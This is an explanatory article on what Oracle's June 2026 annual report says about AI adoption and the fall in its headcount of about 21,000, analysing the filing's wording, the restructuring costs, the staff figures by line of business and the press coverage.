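# What Oracle's June 2026 annual report says about AI and job cuts

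## What kind of document is this, and what had happened at Oracle before it?

On 22 June 2026 Oracle, an American software and cloud computing company, filed its annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) puts the company's staff at about 141,000 on 31 May. Oracle also wrote, in a list of risks to investors, that its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) had reduced its workforce and might continue to do so. Reuters (2026) compared the staff figure with the previous year's 162,000 and reported a fall of about 21,000 people, or 13%, "partly driven by the adoption of AI".

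The staff figure and the remark about AI appear several pages apart, in parts of the report that have different purposes, so it helps to know how an annual report works before interpreting them.

### The annual report and its parts

Form 10-K is the annual report that most companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file with the SEC. Foreign companies usually file on other forms. Companies that file a 10-K also file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. According to the SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the SEC prescribes the topics and their order, and the company writes the text. The SEC does not vouch for the report's accuracy, but its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the company's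 chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the report.

Anyone can read a 10-K for free on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. It is written for people deciding whether to buy, keep or sell a company's shares, and for the analysts who advise them. Journalists read 10-Ks too, because companies must include things in them that they would not choose to put in a press release. A 10-K is not written for employees, or to explain why a particular engineer lost her job.

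Oracle's report runs to more than a hundred pages, of which four parts matter here.

Item 1, "Business", describes what the company sells and whom it competes with. It also gives Oracle's staff total, broken down by line of business and between the United States and the rest of the world. The total is a rounded count of full-time employees on the last day of the financial year, so the change from one year to the next is the net result of hiring, resignations and dismissals.

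Item 1A, "Risk Factors", lists what could make an investment in the company risky, in order to warn investors. Companies generally put the most important risks first, and the SEC notes that in practice they describe the risks themselves and not how they are addressing them. Oracle's list takes up nineteen pages and ranges from cyberattacks to currency movements. The sentence about AI and jobs appears here, under a heading about the disruption that Oracle's "periodic workforce restructurings" can cause.

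Item 7 is management's discussion, in which Oracle's leaders explain the year's results. SEC rules require them to describe any known trends that could materially affect those results. A reader who wants to know how much money or labour AI had saved Oracle would naturally look here first.

Item 8 contains the financial statements and the notes that explain them. One note covers restructuring, an accounting label for the cost of reorganising a business, which at Oracle is mostly severance pay. An independent accountant audits these statements and notes, including the severance figures, but not the headcount in Item 1 or the sentence about AI in Item 1A.

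### From databases to data centres

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. The company is best known for its database software, which businesses and governments use to store and search their records. It also sells programs for accounting, payroll, supply chains and hospitals, along with servers and consulting. Customers used to buy a licence and run the software on their own machines, but more and more now pay Oracle to run it for them over the internet, an arrangement known as cloud computing.

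Oracle reports that cloud services grew from 37% of its revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026, the year ending 31 May 2026. The cloud business includes finished applications, such as payroll software, and infrastructure, which means renting out computing power and storage. Infrastructure grew from 35% of cloud revenue to 53% over the same period, so its share of Oracle's total revenue rose from about 13% to about 27%.

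Renting out computing power requires buildings full of chips, and the customers who need the most chips are the companies that train and run AI models. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and TikTok among the large customers Oracle was building capacity for. Newser's *Oracle shares difficult news with thousands of employees* (2026) puts the OpenAI contract alone at $300 billion. Oracle is also a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centres in the United States.

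The clearest measure of these commitments is Oracle's remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for work that customers have signed for and Oracle has yet to deliver. These stood at $455 billion at the end of August 2025. Oracle (2026) announced in June that they had reached $638 billion by the end of May. By comparison, Oracle expected revenue of $67 billion for all of fiscal 2026.

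Most of that money arrives years after the spending. Oracle expected to book only about a tenth of the $455 billion as revenue within twelve months. It had also promised to pay $99.8 billion on leases that had not yet begun, nearly all of them for data centres and running for ten to sixteen years. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) rose to $8.5 billion in the quarter to August 2025, from $2.3 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. In fiscal 2026, its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle, as Reuters points out, has had to burn cash and borrow, while Amazon and Microsoft can pay for their data centres largely out of what they earn.

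### The cuts, June 2025 to June 2026

The job cuts fall under the 2026 Restructuring Plan, which Oracle's management approved some time between June and August 2025. According to the notes to Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 31 August, the company initially expected to spend up to $1.6 billion on the plan. It gave its acquisitions and, in a very broad phrase, "certain other operational activities" as the reasons, and did not mention AI. Oracle recorded $415 million of costs under the plan that quarter but had paid only $62 million of that by the end of August, so most of the severance was still owing.

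In September 2025 Safra Catz, chief executive since 2014, became executive vice chair of the board. Her joint successors were Clay Magouyrk, who had run the cloud infrastructure business, and Mike Sicilia, who had run the division that sells software to particular industries. Management had approved the layoff plan before either of them became chief executive, but both had been promoted to president in June and may well have contributed to it.

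The first outside estimate of large cuts came in January 2026, when analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen calculated that Oracle could save up to $10 billion by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, according to Newser. In February Oracle said it planned to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity. On 5 March Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs. According to a later summary by The Next Web (2026), some of the cuts targeted roles the company expected AI to make redundant. An abstract of the coverage by Bloomberg (2026) also gives a different motive, listing Oracle among technology companies that were cutting staff to offset the high cost of AI. Both explanations were public more than three weeks before anyone received a layoff email.

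Oracle reported its quarterly results on 10 March. The next day it filed a 10-Q that raised the maximum cost of the restructuring plan from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion. CRN reported that Oracle had recorded $982 million of costs by the end of February, so up to about $1.1 billion was still to come.

At 6 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 31 March, Oracle emailed employees in the United States, Canada, India and elsewhere that it had eliminated their jobs and that this was their last working day. It locked them out of its internal systems at once. BenefitsPRO's *Oracle layoffs hit via a 6 am email* (2026), drawing on a Business Insider report, quotes the message as citing "Oracle's current business needs" and "broader organizational change". heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026) relays posts by dismissed employees that mention the health, sales, cloud and customer success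 divisions, as well as NetSuite, Oracle's software business for smaller companies.

The BBC's *Thousands lose their jobs in deep cuts at tech giant Oracle* (2026) found dozens of such posts. Michael Shepherd, a senior manager who kept his job, wrote that the people leaving included senior engineers, architects and program managers, and that Oracle had not chosen them for poor performance. Several dismissed employees said they would receive one month of severance pay.

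Press reports put the number of people who lost their jobs that day at between 10,000 and 30,000, but there is little evidence for either figure. The 10,000 comes from a single employee, who told the BBC about a drop in the number of colleagues active on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Oracle was locking people out of its systems that day, so the drop is some evidence of the scale of the cuts, but it is only one person's observation. The 30,000 is the top of a range TD Cowen gave in January, more than two months before the dismissals, when it was estimating how much cuts of that size would save. By 31 March, The Next Web was reporting the range as a forecast, saying that TD Cowen expected the cuts to "hit between 20,000 and 30,000 employees", which it called roughly 18% of the workforce. That percentage fits only the upper figure, since 20,000 is about 12% of Oracle's 162,000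 employees.

CNBC's wording was the most careful. It cited two people familiar with the matter and said only that Oracle was laying off "thousands". Singh and Dey (2026) repeated this for Reuters in *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* and added the only firm number reported that day, which came from a legal notice Oracle had filed in Washington state. US law requires employers to give at least 60 days' warning of large layoffs, and the notice covered 491 people who worked in Oracle's Seattle offices or remotely in the state. Their dismissal was to take effect on 1 June 2026, one day after Oracle's year-end staff count, so the 141,000 may include some people who had stopped working two months earlier.

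The annual report followed on 22 June. Oracle's severance and other exit costs for fiscal 2026 came to $1.84 billion, according to Reuters, up from $374 million the year before. Oracle had recorded $982 million by the end of February, so nearly half of the year's total fell in the last three months, allowing for small adjustments to older plans. That fits the accounts of a large round of layoffs on 31 March.

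The fall of 21,000 is within TD Cowen's range, but this doesn't confirm the bank's estimate because the two numbers measure different things. The 21,000 is the net change in headcount over twelve months, and the dismissals of 31 March account for an unknown share of it. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle lays off 21,000 employees in just 12 months* (2026) wrongly treats the whole fall as layoffs. If Oracle hired anyone during the year, more than 21,000 people left, and some of them will have left by choice.

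### What Oracle had confirmed before 22 June

Oracle said very little in public about the dismissals. It declined to comment to Reuters and the BBC at the end of March. The press got the emails from people who had received them. When CRN wanted a figure for Oracle's workforce in March, the latest available was still 162,000, from May 2025.

Oracle had disclosed the restructuring plan and its cost in its quarterly reports, and the 491 job cuts in Washington state under the layoff law. Both disclosures were mandatory, and neither gave a company-wide number of dismissals.

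Oracle had been more forthcoming about AI, which it discussed voluntarily. In its results statement of 10 March, three weeks before the emails, Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it had been reorganising its product development teams into smaller groups. It said the technology let it build more software in less time "with fewer people". In a remark the BBC quoted after the layoffs, Sicilia likewise credited AI coding tools with "enabling smaller engineering teams" to deliver more to customers.

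Oracle said on 10 March that it needed fewer people to write its software, and it dismissed senior engineers three weeks later, so it was reasonable for reporters to connect the two. But the statement was about product development, and the March cuts also reached sales and customer success. It also appeared in a document meant to persuade investors that Oracle was becoming more profitable, and smaller teams help make that case. A company can also shrink a team without dismissing anyone, by moving people elsewhere or not replacing those who leave. The day after the layoffs, the BBC reported that nobody outside the company yet knew whether they were related to its spending on AI.

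## What exactly does the filing say about AI and jobs?

The statement about AI is a single 24-word sentence on page 22 of Oracle's annual report, the third in a risk factor headed "Our periodic workforce restructurings and reorganizations can be disruptive". Oracle refers to "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations" and says these "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce."

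The two sentences before that one make different claims, which are easy to confuse with it, so the passage is best read in order.

### The plan that "will continue"

Oracle opened the passage with its existing restructuring plan, under which "we have made, and will continue to make, adjustments to our workforce". The reasons it gave include acquisitions, performance problems, changes in management, products or strategy, and "other internal and external considerations". The list doesn't mention AI, although the last item could cover almost anything. Oracle then added that it may start new restructuring plans, and the sentence about AI follows.

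Oracle wrote "will" about adjustments under the plan but "may" about reductions that result from AI, so it did not predict that AI will go on eliminating jobs at the company. Oracle also did not write that the cuts would grow as it uses more AI, although that is natural to expect and may turn out to be true.

The AI sentence uses a stock formula, which in a list of risks means that something has happened and could happen again, without indicating how likely that is. In its fiscal 2025 report, Oracle wrote that it had faced rising energy costs for data centres and "may continue to face" them. The paragraph right after the AI sentence has a close variant, in which restructurings "have resulted, and may in the future result" in higher costs. Oracle used firmer wording for shortages of chips and other components, in the same list of risks as the AI sentence: "We expect these factors will continue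 to impact us in the future."

On page 1 of the report, Oracle lists "may" and "will" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, which are statements about the future that US law partly shields from investors' lawsuits. The words "have resulted" refer to the past.

### What "have resulted" covers

The past tense made news, and reasonably so, because much of any risk section describes things that might go wrong, while Oracle was reporting something that had already happened. Oracle also used a causal verb, writing that AI had "resulted" in reductions. This is fairly direct for a document of this kind. Oracle could have written that AI had made it possible to manage with fewer people, or that it had reduced staff while adopting AI.

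The sentence also includes no number, date, department, country or tool. It would be true whether Oracle had lost ten jobs to AI or ten thousand. "Have resulted" covers any time up to June 2026, so some of the reductions could have come before fiscal 2026 began.

The phrase "across our operations" refers to Oracle's own use of AI, not to the data centres it builds for customers such as OpenAI, though press reports also connect the cost of those data centres with the layoffs. Readers can only guess which tools Oracle had in mind. The most obvious candidates are the code generators it praised in March, but Oracle also states elsewhere in the report that it runs its own business on the products it sells, and it describes its cloud applications as having AI built in. "AI technologies" could therefore mean anything from a programmer's coding assistant to an automated step in the payroll. "Across"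 suggests that more than one part of the company is involved, but the phrase doesn't specify which parts.

The phrase "reductions to our workforce" could mean dismissals or posts left empty when people resign. In the next risk factor, Oracle warns that it may incur "expenses associated with workforce reductions". Leaving a post empty costs nothing in severance, so Oracle seems to use the term mainly for dismissals. If it used the term the same way a few paragraphs earlier, then by Oracle's own account at least some people lost their jobs because of AI. This inference rests on word choice, so it is weak evidence.

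### "In addition"

The AI sentence opens with the words "In addition", and these are harder to interpret than they look.

On one reading, AI is another reason for the cuts Oracle makes under its restructuring plan, alongside reasons such as management changes and acquisitions. On another, AI leads to reductions in addition to those under the plan. For example, a manager might not replace a support agent who leaves because software now answers the easy questions, which would require neither a restructuring plan nor severance.

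The text slightly supports the first reading. The paragraph after the AI sentence begins "These types of restructurings", which makes most sense if Oracle regards everything it has just described, including AI-related reductions, as restructuring. But "these types" could also refer only to the existing plan and possible future ones. When Oracle explained the plan to investors in December 2025, it wrote about efficiency and its emphasis on cloud products but did not mention AI.

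The restructuring plan's total includes severance costs for the AI-related cuts only if those cuts fall under the plan. If they don't, some of AI's effect on jobs at Oracle may never appear in the restructuring figures. Either way, Oracle listed AI alongside its other reasons without ranking them, so the passage doesn't support the idea that AI was the main one.

### What changed from the year before

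Oracle's annual report for fiscal 2025 has a risk factor with the same heading and mostly the same text, but that version does not mention AI. The last four sentences are identical in both years and warn of skill shortages, lost institutional knowledge, damaged morale, the effects of hiring freezes and savings that might not happen.

The table shows the changes to that risk factor, and then the additions about AI in the next risk factor, which covers hiring and keeping staff.

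| Subject | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How Oracle restructures | It does so "periodically" | It has a plan in place and "will continue" to make adjustments under it |
| New restructuring plans | No mention | Oracle may start them |
| AI and staff reductions | No mention | AI has led to reductions and may lead to more |
| Effect on productivity | "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust to the restructuring" | "reduced productivity" |
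| Hiring AI specialists | Competition for skilled staff is intense, "especially in the AI field" | The same, and hiring people with expertise in AI computing has become "increasingly difficult" |
| Retraining staff to use AI tools | No mention | Oracle may not succeed at it |

Oracle's list of risks already included AI in fiscal 2025, when the company warned that its AI products might not work as expected or sell as well as competitors' products, and that AI experts were hard to hire. Those warnings were about AI that Oracle made and sold, while the new sentence is about Oracle's own use of AI, with fewer employees as the result.

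The other reasons, including management changes, product changes and performance issues, appear in the fiscal 2025 report in the same words and the same order. Oracle published that list before it dismissed anyone under the 2026 Restructuring Plan, so the list can hardly explain why it made the fiscal 2026 cuts in particular. It describes why Oracle restructures in general. AI is the only reason in the passage that Oracle added for this report. That doesn't make AI the biggest reason, but it does mean that someone at Oracle thought the old list no longer covered everything, which makes the AI sentence more informative than the text carried over from the earlier report.

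The change to the productivity warning attracted less attention. In fiscal 2025, Oracle described a temporary drop in productivity while employees adjusted to a restructuring. A year later, it removed the word "temporarily" and the explanation that employees needed time to adjust. Oracle now says only that restructurings have reduced productivity and may do so again.

Oracle may have removed the limit on its warning, without replacing it, because the cuts were much larger this time and it was no longer confident that their effects would pass quickly. Or a lawyer may have cut the reassuring words because a warning protects a company better without them. Oracle gave no reason, and the edit alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Oracle has not reported a lasting fall in productivity.

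The edit is in tension with Oracle's other statements about AI. In March Oracle called its reorganised, AI-assisted development teams "smaller, more agile and productive groups". In June it warned that restructurings reduce productivity, one sentence after listing AI as a cause of staff reductions. Both statements can be true, because developers with good tools may produce more while the company as a whole loses people who knew how things worked. The difference is also to be expected, since the March claim comes from a results statement and the June warning from a list of risks. Still, the warning is relevant context for anyone quoting the March claim.

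### The warning about retraining

The last row of the table comes from the risk factor headed "We may lose key employees or may be unable to hire enough qualified employees". Oracle added there that AI tools may require "new skills and capabilities", and that it "may not be successful in reskilling current employees", meaning training them for different work.

This sentence describes only possibilities. The risk is to Oracle, which could find itself with staff who lack the skills it needs. Oracle did not report that retraining had failed or say what the training consists of. It also did not say that it would dismiss employees who fail to learn the new tools, though readers could easily infer this because the AI sentence is only a few lines above.

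Besides saying that AI makes its workforce smaller, Oracle warns in the reskilling sentence that AI changes the work of the employees who remain. Just before that, it says it has trouble recruiting and keeping people with expertise in AI computing, because demand for AI infrastructure has grown so much. Within a single page, Oracle describes having too many employees for some kinds of work and too few for others. Both can be true because a dismissed sales manager cannot simply move to designing clusters of AI chips. "AI reduces the workforce" is therefore an incomplete summary of what Oracle told investors about AI and its staff.

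### When the AI sentence first appeared

A company must use its quarterly Form 10-Q to disclose any material changes to the risk factors in its last 10-K. If Oracle had concluded early in fiscal 2026 that AI was shrinking its workforce, and considered this material to investors, it could have included the sentence in a 10-Q.

Oracle's 10-Qs of September and December 2025 only referred readers back to the risk factors in the fiscal 2025 annual report. The AI sentence therefore entered Oracle's periodic reports after 11 December 2025, the date of the second 10-Q, and no later than 22 June 2026. Only the 10-Q of 11 March could have carried it before the 10-K. The restructuring was already well under way by December. Oracle had recorded $808 million of restructuring expenses in the six months to 30 November, about five times as much as in the same months of 2024.

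Oracle had already linked AI to staffing before the June report. Its results statement of 10 March credited AI with letting it build more software "with fewer people". Oracle (2026) attached a copy to a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports, so the statement was in the SEC's public database in March.

The June sentence is more explicit than the March one about the loss of jobs, but less specific about where AI caused it. In March, Oracle wrote only about the size of teams, and it named product development as the department and AI code generation as the kind of tool. In June, it wrote about its "operations" in general and said the effect was a smaller workforce.

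Oracle (2026) did not give AI as a reason for having fewer employees when it published its results for the year on 10 June, twelve days before the annual report. Throughout that statement, it presented AI as a source of demand, new products and better healthcare. It attributed a record operating profit (by a measure that leaves out restructuring costs, among other things) to revenue growth and to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". Oracle did not explain the phrase, but it very probably refers at least in part to the dismissals of 31 March, which fell in that quarter.

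Each of these results statements ends with a short list of the main risks to the business. The March and June 2026 lists did not include disruption from restructuring. By September, Oracle had added "disruptions from our period workforce restructurings" (presumably a slip for "periodic"). The new item does not mention AI.

### How the press reported it

Oracle's report mentions the fall of 21,000 in headcount and the use of AI in separate parts. Most of the coverage put the two together. It is reasonable to mention both in one article, but reporters often linked them in a way that Oracle did not.

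Reuters linked them with the phrase "partly driven by". GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) used the same words about Oracle's restructuring of its business. "Partly" is fair, because Oracle's passage lists AI alongside half a dozen other reasons, which GDN Online also reported. But the phrase goes slightly beyond the filing, because it ties AI to the events of one particular year and Oracle's sentence has no date.

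The headline of Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* continues with "citing AI as one of the reasons", which is close to what Oracle wrote. But the first half treats the net fall in headcount as a count of layoffs, so the headline implies that Oracle gave a reason for 21,000 dismissals when it never reported that many. The article itself is more precise. It distinguishes the adjustments that "will continue" from the reductions that "may continue", and quotes Oracle on the reductions.

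CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* (2026) goes furthest, with a headline that continues "Its Own Filing Says AI Is a Big Part of Why". Nothing in Oracle's sentence about AI supports "big". The article also presents the annual report as quantifying the 31 March layoffs and AI's "driving role" in them, but that sentence contains no numbers and does not mention 31 March or any other date.

Writing for Quartz, Tolomia (2026) reported that Oracle had "slashed 21,000 jobs" and quoted the filing's sentence about AI in full except for its opening words, "In addition". Without those words, readers can't tell that Oracle had just listed other reasons for changing its workforce, so AI looks like the whole explanation.

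## How many of the 21,000 jobs does the filing attribute to AI?

Oracle listed AI as a cause of staff reductions but did not say how many of the 21,000 jobs, or what share of them, AI accounts for.

The American Bazaar (2026) correctly reported that Oracle had not specified how many positions each factor affected. Oracle did link AI to job cuts in the risk factor about restructuring, but some coverage understated the connection. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as AI Silently Reshapes Its Operating Model* (2026) reported that Oracle "did not explicitly link the cuts to AI-automation".

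The American Bazaar added that Oracle had not identified the business units involved. The passage about restructuring does not name them, but Oracle's annual reports give staff numbers by line of business, so comparing two years' reports shows which lines lost staff.

### Where the staff numbers fell

The figures for May 2025 come from Oracle's previous annual report and those for May 2026 from Oracle's latest. The changes are simple subtraction.

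| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
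| **All employees** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| In the United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| In other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

Oracle appears to round to the nearest thousand, so each change could be off by up to a thousand. This makes little difference for research and development but a lot for hardware, where the real fall could be anywhere from a few people to nearly 2,000.

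One staff label changed between the two reports, from "cloud services and license support operations" in 2025 to "cloud and software" in 2026. The new label probably covers the same people. Oracle renamed the whole business from "cloud and license" to "cloud and software" early in fiscal 2026, and both reports give the same fiscal 2025 cost for this line, $10,827 million. Oracle would normally have restated that figure if it had moved a department in or out. The fiscal 2025 costs of the other lines match too. But these figures only compare costs, and neither report defines the staff categories, so a small reshuffle is still possible.

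Employees also move between lines without leaving Oracle, so a transfer from sales to services lowers one count and raises the other. Oracle filled 20% of its open positions above entry level from inside the company in fiscal 2026.

Research and development lost about 7,000 people and sales and marketing lost about 6,000, together accounting for 13,000 of the 21,000 jobs. Research and development is by far the largest line, and it would have lost about 6,500 people if every line had shrunk by the company-wide 13%. Rounding could explain the difference. Sales and marketing is the outlier among the large lines, because it would have lost only about 4,000 people at that rate.

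### Which of the falls fit AI?

Job cuts caused by AI would most likely show up in research and development, because AI tools have advanced furthest in programming and Oracle said in March that AI was letting smaller teams build more software. Research and development lost 7,000 people, which is consistent with that statement, but it shrank only slightly faster than the rest of the company. If AI coding tools had been the main cause of the cuts, the difference would probably have been clearer. Oracle may have hired cloud infrastructure engineers while cutting other programmers, so the net figure could understate the cuts to those programmers, but the table doesn't show whether this happened.

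Research and development staff fell by 14%, yet Oracle reports that employee-related expenses there rose by $234 million. Most of the rise was stock-based pay. Timing probably explains the rest, since the staff count describes a single day and the expenses cover a whole year. An engineer whose last working day was 31 March had worked ten of the twelve months, and Oracle records severance on a separate line. CRN's figure for restructuring costs up to the end of February also implies that a large part of the year's cuts came in the final quarter. The rise in pay therefore doesn't show whether Oracle saved money by cutting developers.

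Oracle also spent $132 million more on computer equipment for research and development, but it doesn't say what the equipment is for. It could include machines that run AI tools for Oracle's own programmers, or it could just as well be equipment for developing new cloud products.

The fall in sales and marketing jobs is harder to interpret. AI tools can research potential customers, draft emails and prepare quotes, so they may account for some of the 6,000 jobs. Oracle may also need fewer salespeople because its business is shifting towards a few large customers. Sales of software licences fell by 9% in fiscal 2026, while cloud infrastructure revenue rose by 77%, and the biggest infrastructure customers are a small number of AI companies. A contract with OpenAI requires lawyers and negotiators rather than thousands of sales representatives calling on mid-sized businesses. Oracle did not give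 this as a reason, so it is only an inference, but the shift would produce the same fall in the table even if AI tools had replaced no one.

In services, which is mostly consulting, staff fell by 8% while revenue grew by 10%. This would fit with AI having taken over part of the consultants' work, but some of the work may have passed to external contractors, who don't appear in the staff total. Oracle reports that the services business spent $54 million less on employees and $37 million more on contractors.

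The cloud and software line includes people who run Oracle's data centres and people who support its customers. AI is well suited to answering routine support questions. Running new data centres needs more staff, at least for now, so a 10% fall could combine a larger cut in support staff with growth elsewhere. Bloomberg also reported a hiring freeze in the cloud unit in March, and a freeze shrinks a team because people who resign aren't replaced.

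General and administrative staff work in finance, law, human resources and internal IT. Much of their work is the kind of paperwork AI tools handle, but their number fell by only 8%, less than headcount across the company. Hardware headcount fell by the largest percentage, although AI is a less obvious explanation there than in any other group.

The falls in headcount therefore match the work AI can do only loosely. Even a closer match wouldn't show whether AI caused them, because the categories are so broad. Research and development could have 7,000 fewer people because AI now writes the code they used to write, or because Oracle stopped developing some older products. Oracle has published none of the information needed to tell these explanations apart: which teams shrank, when they shrank, and whether teams that adopted AI tools early shrank more than similar teams that didn't.

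Moving work abroad can also cut American jobs, for reasons unrelated to AI. Oracle's staff fell faster in the United States than abroad, and the company writes in its risk factors that, "to manage expenses", it hires in countries where expertise costs less. If US staff had fallen at the company-wide rate, Oracle would have lost about 7,500 people there instead of 9,000. The difference is modest, and rounding could account for part of it.

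### Why 21,000 is not a count of dismissals

An invented example shows how little a net headcount change reveals about dismissals.

Two companies can both shrink by 13%, as Oracle did, even if one dismisses nearly seven times as many people as the other. Suppose each starts the year with 1,000 employees and ends it with 870. The first dismisses 200 people, another 80 resign, and it hires 150. The second dismisses 30, another 120 resign, and it hires 20.

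Oracle did not report its hires, resignations or dismissals for the year, but it almost certainly had some of each. If one in twenty of its 162,000 employees resigned, that would be about 8,000 people. There are also signs of hiring. Oracle must have either hired outsiders for the posts above entry level that it did not fill internally or left those posts open. Average tenure was about eight years in both reports, and the share of employees with at least ten years' service rose only from 30% to 31%. If Oracle had hired nobody, everyone who stayed would have gained a year, so the flat average suggests that new people arrived, though rounding could hide most of a year's increase.

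Even so, the number of dismissals could be above or below 21,000, depending on how many people resigned.

The number can't be worked out from severance costs either. Oracle recorded roughly $1.8 billion under its 2026 Restructuring Plan, or about $86,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs. That money would cover 30,000 dismissals at an average cost of $60,000, or 15,000 at $120,000. Oracle did not publish an average, and severance practice varies a lot between countries.

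The split of the costs is more informative because it roughly matches the split of the fall in staff. About 42% of the costs were outside Oracle's three businesses (cloud and software, hardware, and services). Employees outside those businesses work mainly in research and development and in administration, which together account for 38% of the fall in staff. The services business accounts for 17% of the costs and 14% of the fall. This suggests that dismissals contributed substantially across the company, and that Oracle did not simply wait for people to leave.

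The 21,000 is a net change in headcount, so it can't be divided into jobs lost to AI and jobs lost for other reasons. If AI had eliminated 5,000 posts and Oracle had hired 5,000 people for other work, the net change would have shown none of AI's effect. If someone resigned from a post that AI had made unnecessary, that post would count towards the 21,000 even though nobody had lost a job.

### What Oracle wrote about the purpose of the cuts

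In management's discussion (Item 7), Oracle writes that it adopted the 2026 Restructuring Plan to improve efficiency, and that most of the plan's initiatives served "our continued emphasis in developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings". This stated purpose does not involve AI tools. Oracle adds that it reinvested some of the savings in the staff, locations and infrastructure that its cloud business needs.

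Oracle connects AI with its restructuring in the risk factors, where it warns investors about possible dangers, and in Note 7 to the financial statements, where it explains the restructuring itself. Management's discussion does not make this connection. In Note 7, Oracle describes the plan as a way to carry out "certain strategic measures" and improve efficiency, including through "the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions".

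Oracle doesn't say in the risk factor whether the reductions it blames on AI are part of the restructuring plan or additional to it. But in the note it describes AI adoption as part of the plan, and the plan's costs are mainly severance, so at least some of those reductions very probably fall under it. The note's phrase "certain functions" is also narrower than "across our operations" in the risk factor, which suggests that AI played a part in restructuring some departments and not others, although Oracle doesn't name them.

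The statement about cloud products deserves limited weight because Oracle used the same sentence in its fiscal 2025 report to describe its previous restructuring plan. Only the name of the plan has changed. The sentence may still be true, but Oracle didn't write it to describe the fiscal 2026 cuts, and it would probably have appeared whatever part AI had played in them.

Oracle gave acquisitions as a reason for the plan in September 2025 (Oracle, 2025) and again in December (Oracle, 2025). By June 2026, it had removed acquisitions from the note's description of the plan and added AI, but kept the plan's name.

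Either the plan itself had changed, or Oracle had decided to describe it differently. The note gives some support to the first explanation, because it says that management "further supplemented" the plan during the year, and Oracle had raised the maximum cost by about $500 million. AI coding tools were probably not the main reason for the extra cuts. A comparison of the December and June figures shows that about 62% of the increase was for the cloud and software business, including its sales force. Only about 20% was for employees outside the three businesses, where Oracle counts its research and development staff. The extra cuts could still have involved AI in customer support or sales, or they could have been unrelated to AI.

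Oracle gave the BBC another explanation. According to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* (2026), the company said that as its cloud and AI businesses grow, it will "restructure our development group to help ensure we have the right people". Here Oracle attributes the staff changes to the growth of its business selling AI, which is closer to management's discussion than to the risk factor. The statement also covers only development, which accounts for about a third of the fall in headcount.

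These explanations can all be true. If most of the plan's initiatives served the cloud business, AI could still be the reason for some of the others. AI could even account for most of the job cuts, because Oracle was counting initiatives rather than people, and a few large initiatives could include most of the cuts.

The reasons can also overlap. Suppose Oracle wants to spend more on cloud products, so it cuts the team maintaining an old database product that customers run on their own machines from twenty people to twelve. The twelve can keep up because an AI tool now writes their tests and drafts their bug fixes. Oracle could accurately attribute the eight dismissals to its emphasis on the cloud and also report that AI had resulted in a smaller workforce, since it made the cut to fund cloud products and AI let it manage with fewer people. In the note, Oracle describes improving efficiency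 "through" AI, which fits this picture quite well.

Oracle may also have updated the risk factors and the note but overlooked management's discussion. The SEC's rule about material trends gave it some reason to update that section too. The omission might mean that management did not think AI had saved enough labour to count as a material trend, or that it had not measured the saving.

Oracle may have no number to give. In the example of the database team, it could attribute all eight dismissals to AI, because without the tool it would have needed to keep those people. It could also attribute none of them to AI, because without the cloud strategy it would not have made the cut. To publish a company-wide figure, Oracle would have to choose a rule for such cases and apply it to thousands of jobs.

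## Does the filing say that more cuts are coming?

Oracle warned investors in June that more job cuts would follow under its existing restructuring plan, saying it "will continue" to adjust its workforce. It was less certain about other cuts, saying that it "may" also start new plans and that AI "may continue" to reduce its staff. Oracle gave no dates or number of jobs for any of this.

In Note 7 to the financial statements, Oracle estimated that the 2026 Restructuring Plan would cost up to $2.1 billion, and it had recorded $1.8 billion of that by 31 May. The remaining $0.3 billion is a rough guide to how much cutting was still to come under that plan.

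Given Oracle's history, the remark that it may start new plans is more than routine caution. The previous plan began in fiscal 2024. Management enlarged it the next year to cover "additional actions that we expected to take", and the work was substantially complete by 31 May 2025. Within three months, management had approved the 2026 plan. A reader in June 2026 could therefore reasonably expect Oracle to enlarge the current plan, or to replace it once its budget was spent.

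Further cuts due to AI are harder to check. Oracle's accounts don't separate out severance for workers replaced by AI, so they can show that cuts continued but not that AI caused them.

### How Oracle records the cost

When management approves a restructuring plan, Oracle estimates the most it expects to spend. This estimate doesn't reduce profit. Oracle records the expense later, as particular dismissals become definite. Under US accounting rules, that is often when the company tells employees what they will receive. If a law or standing policy already entitles them to severance, the company must record the cost once payment is probable and it can estimate the amount, which can be earlier. Any recorded cost that Oracle hasn't yet paid is a liability on its balance sheet.

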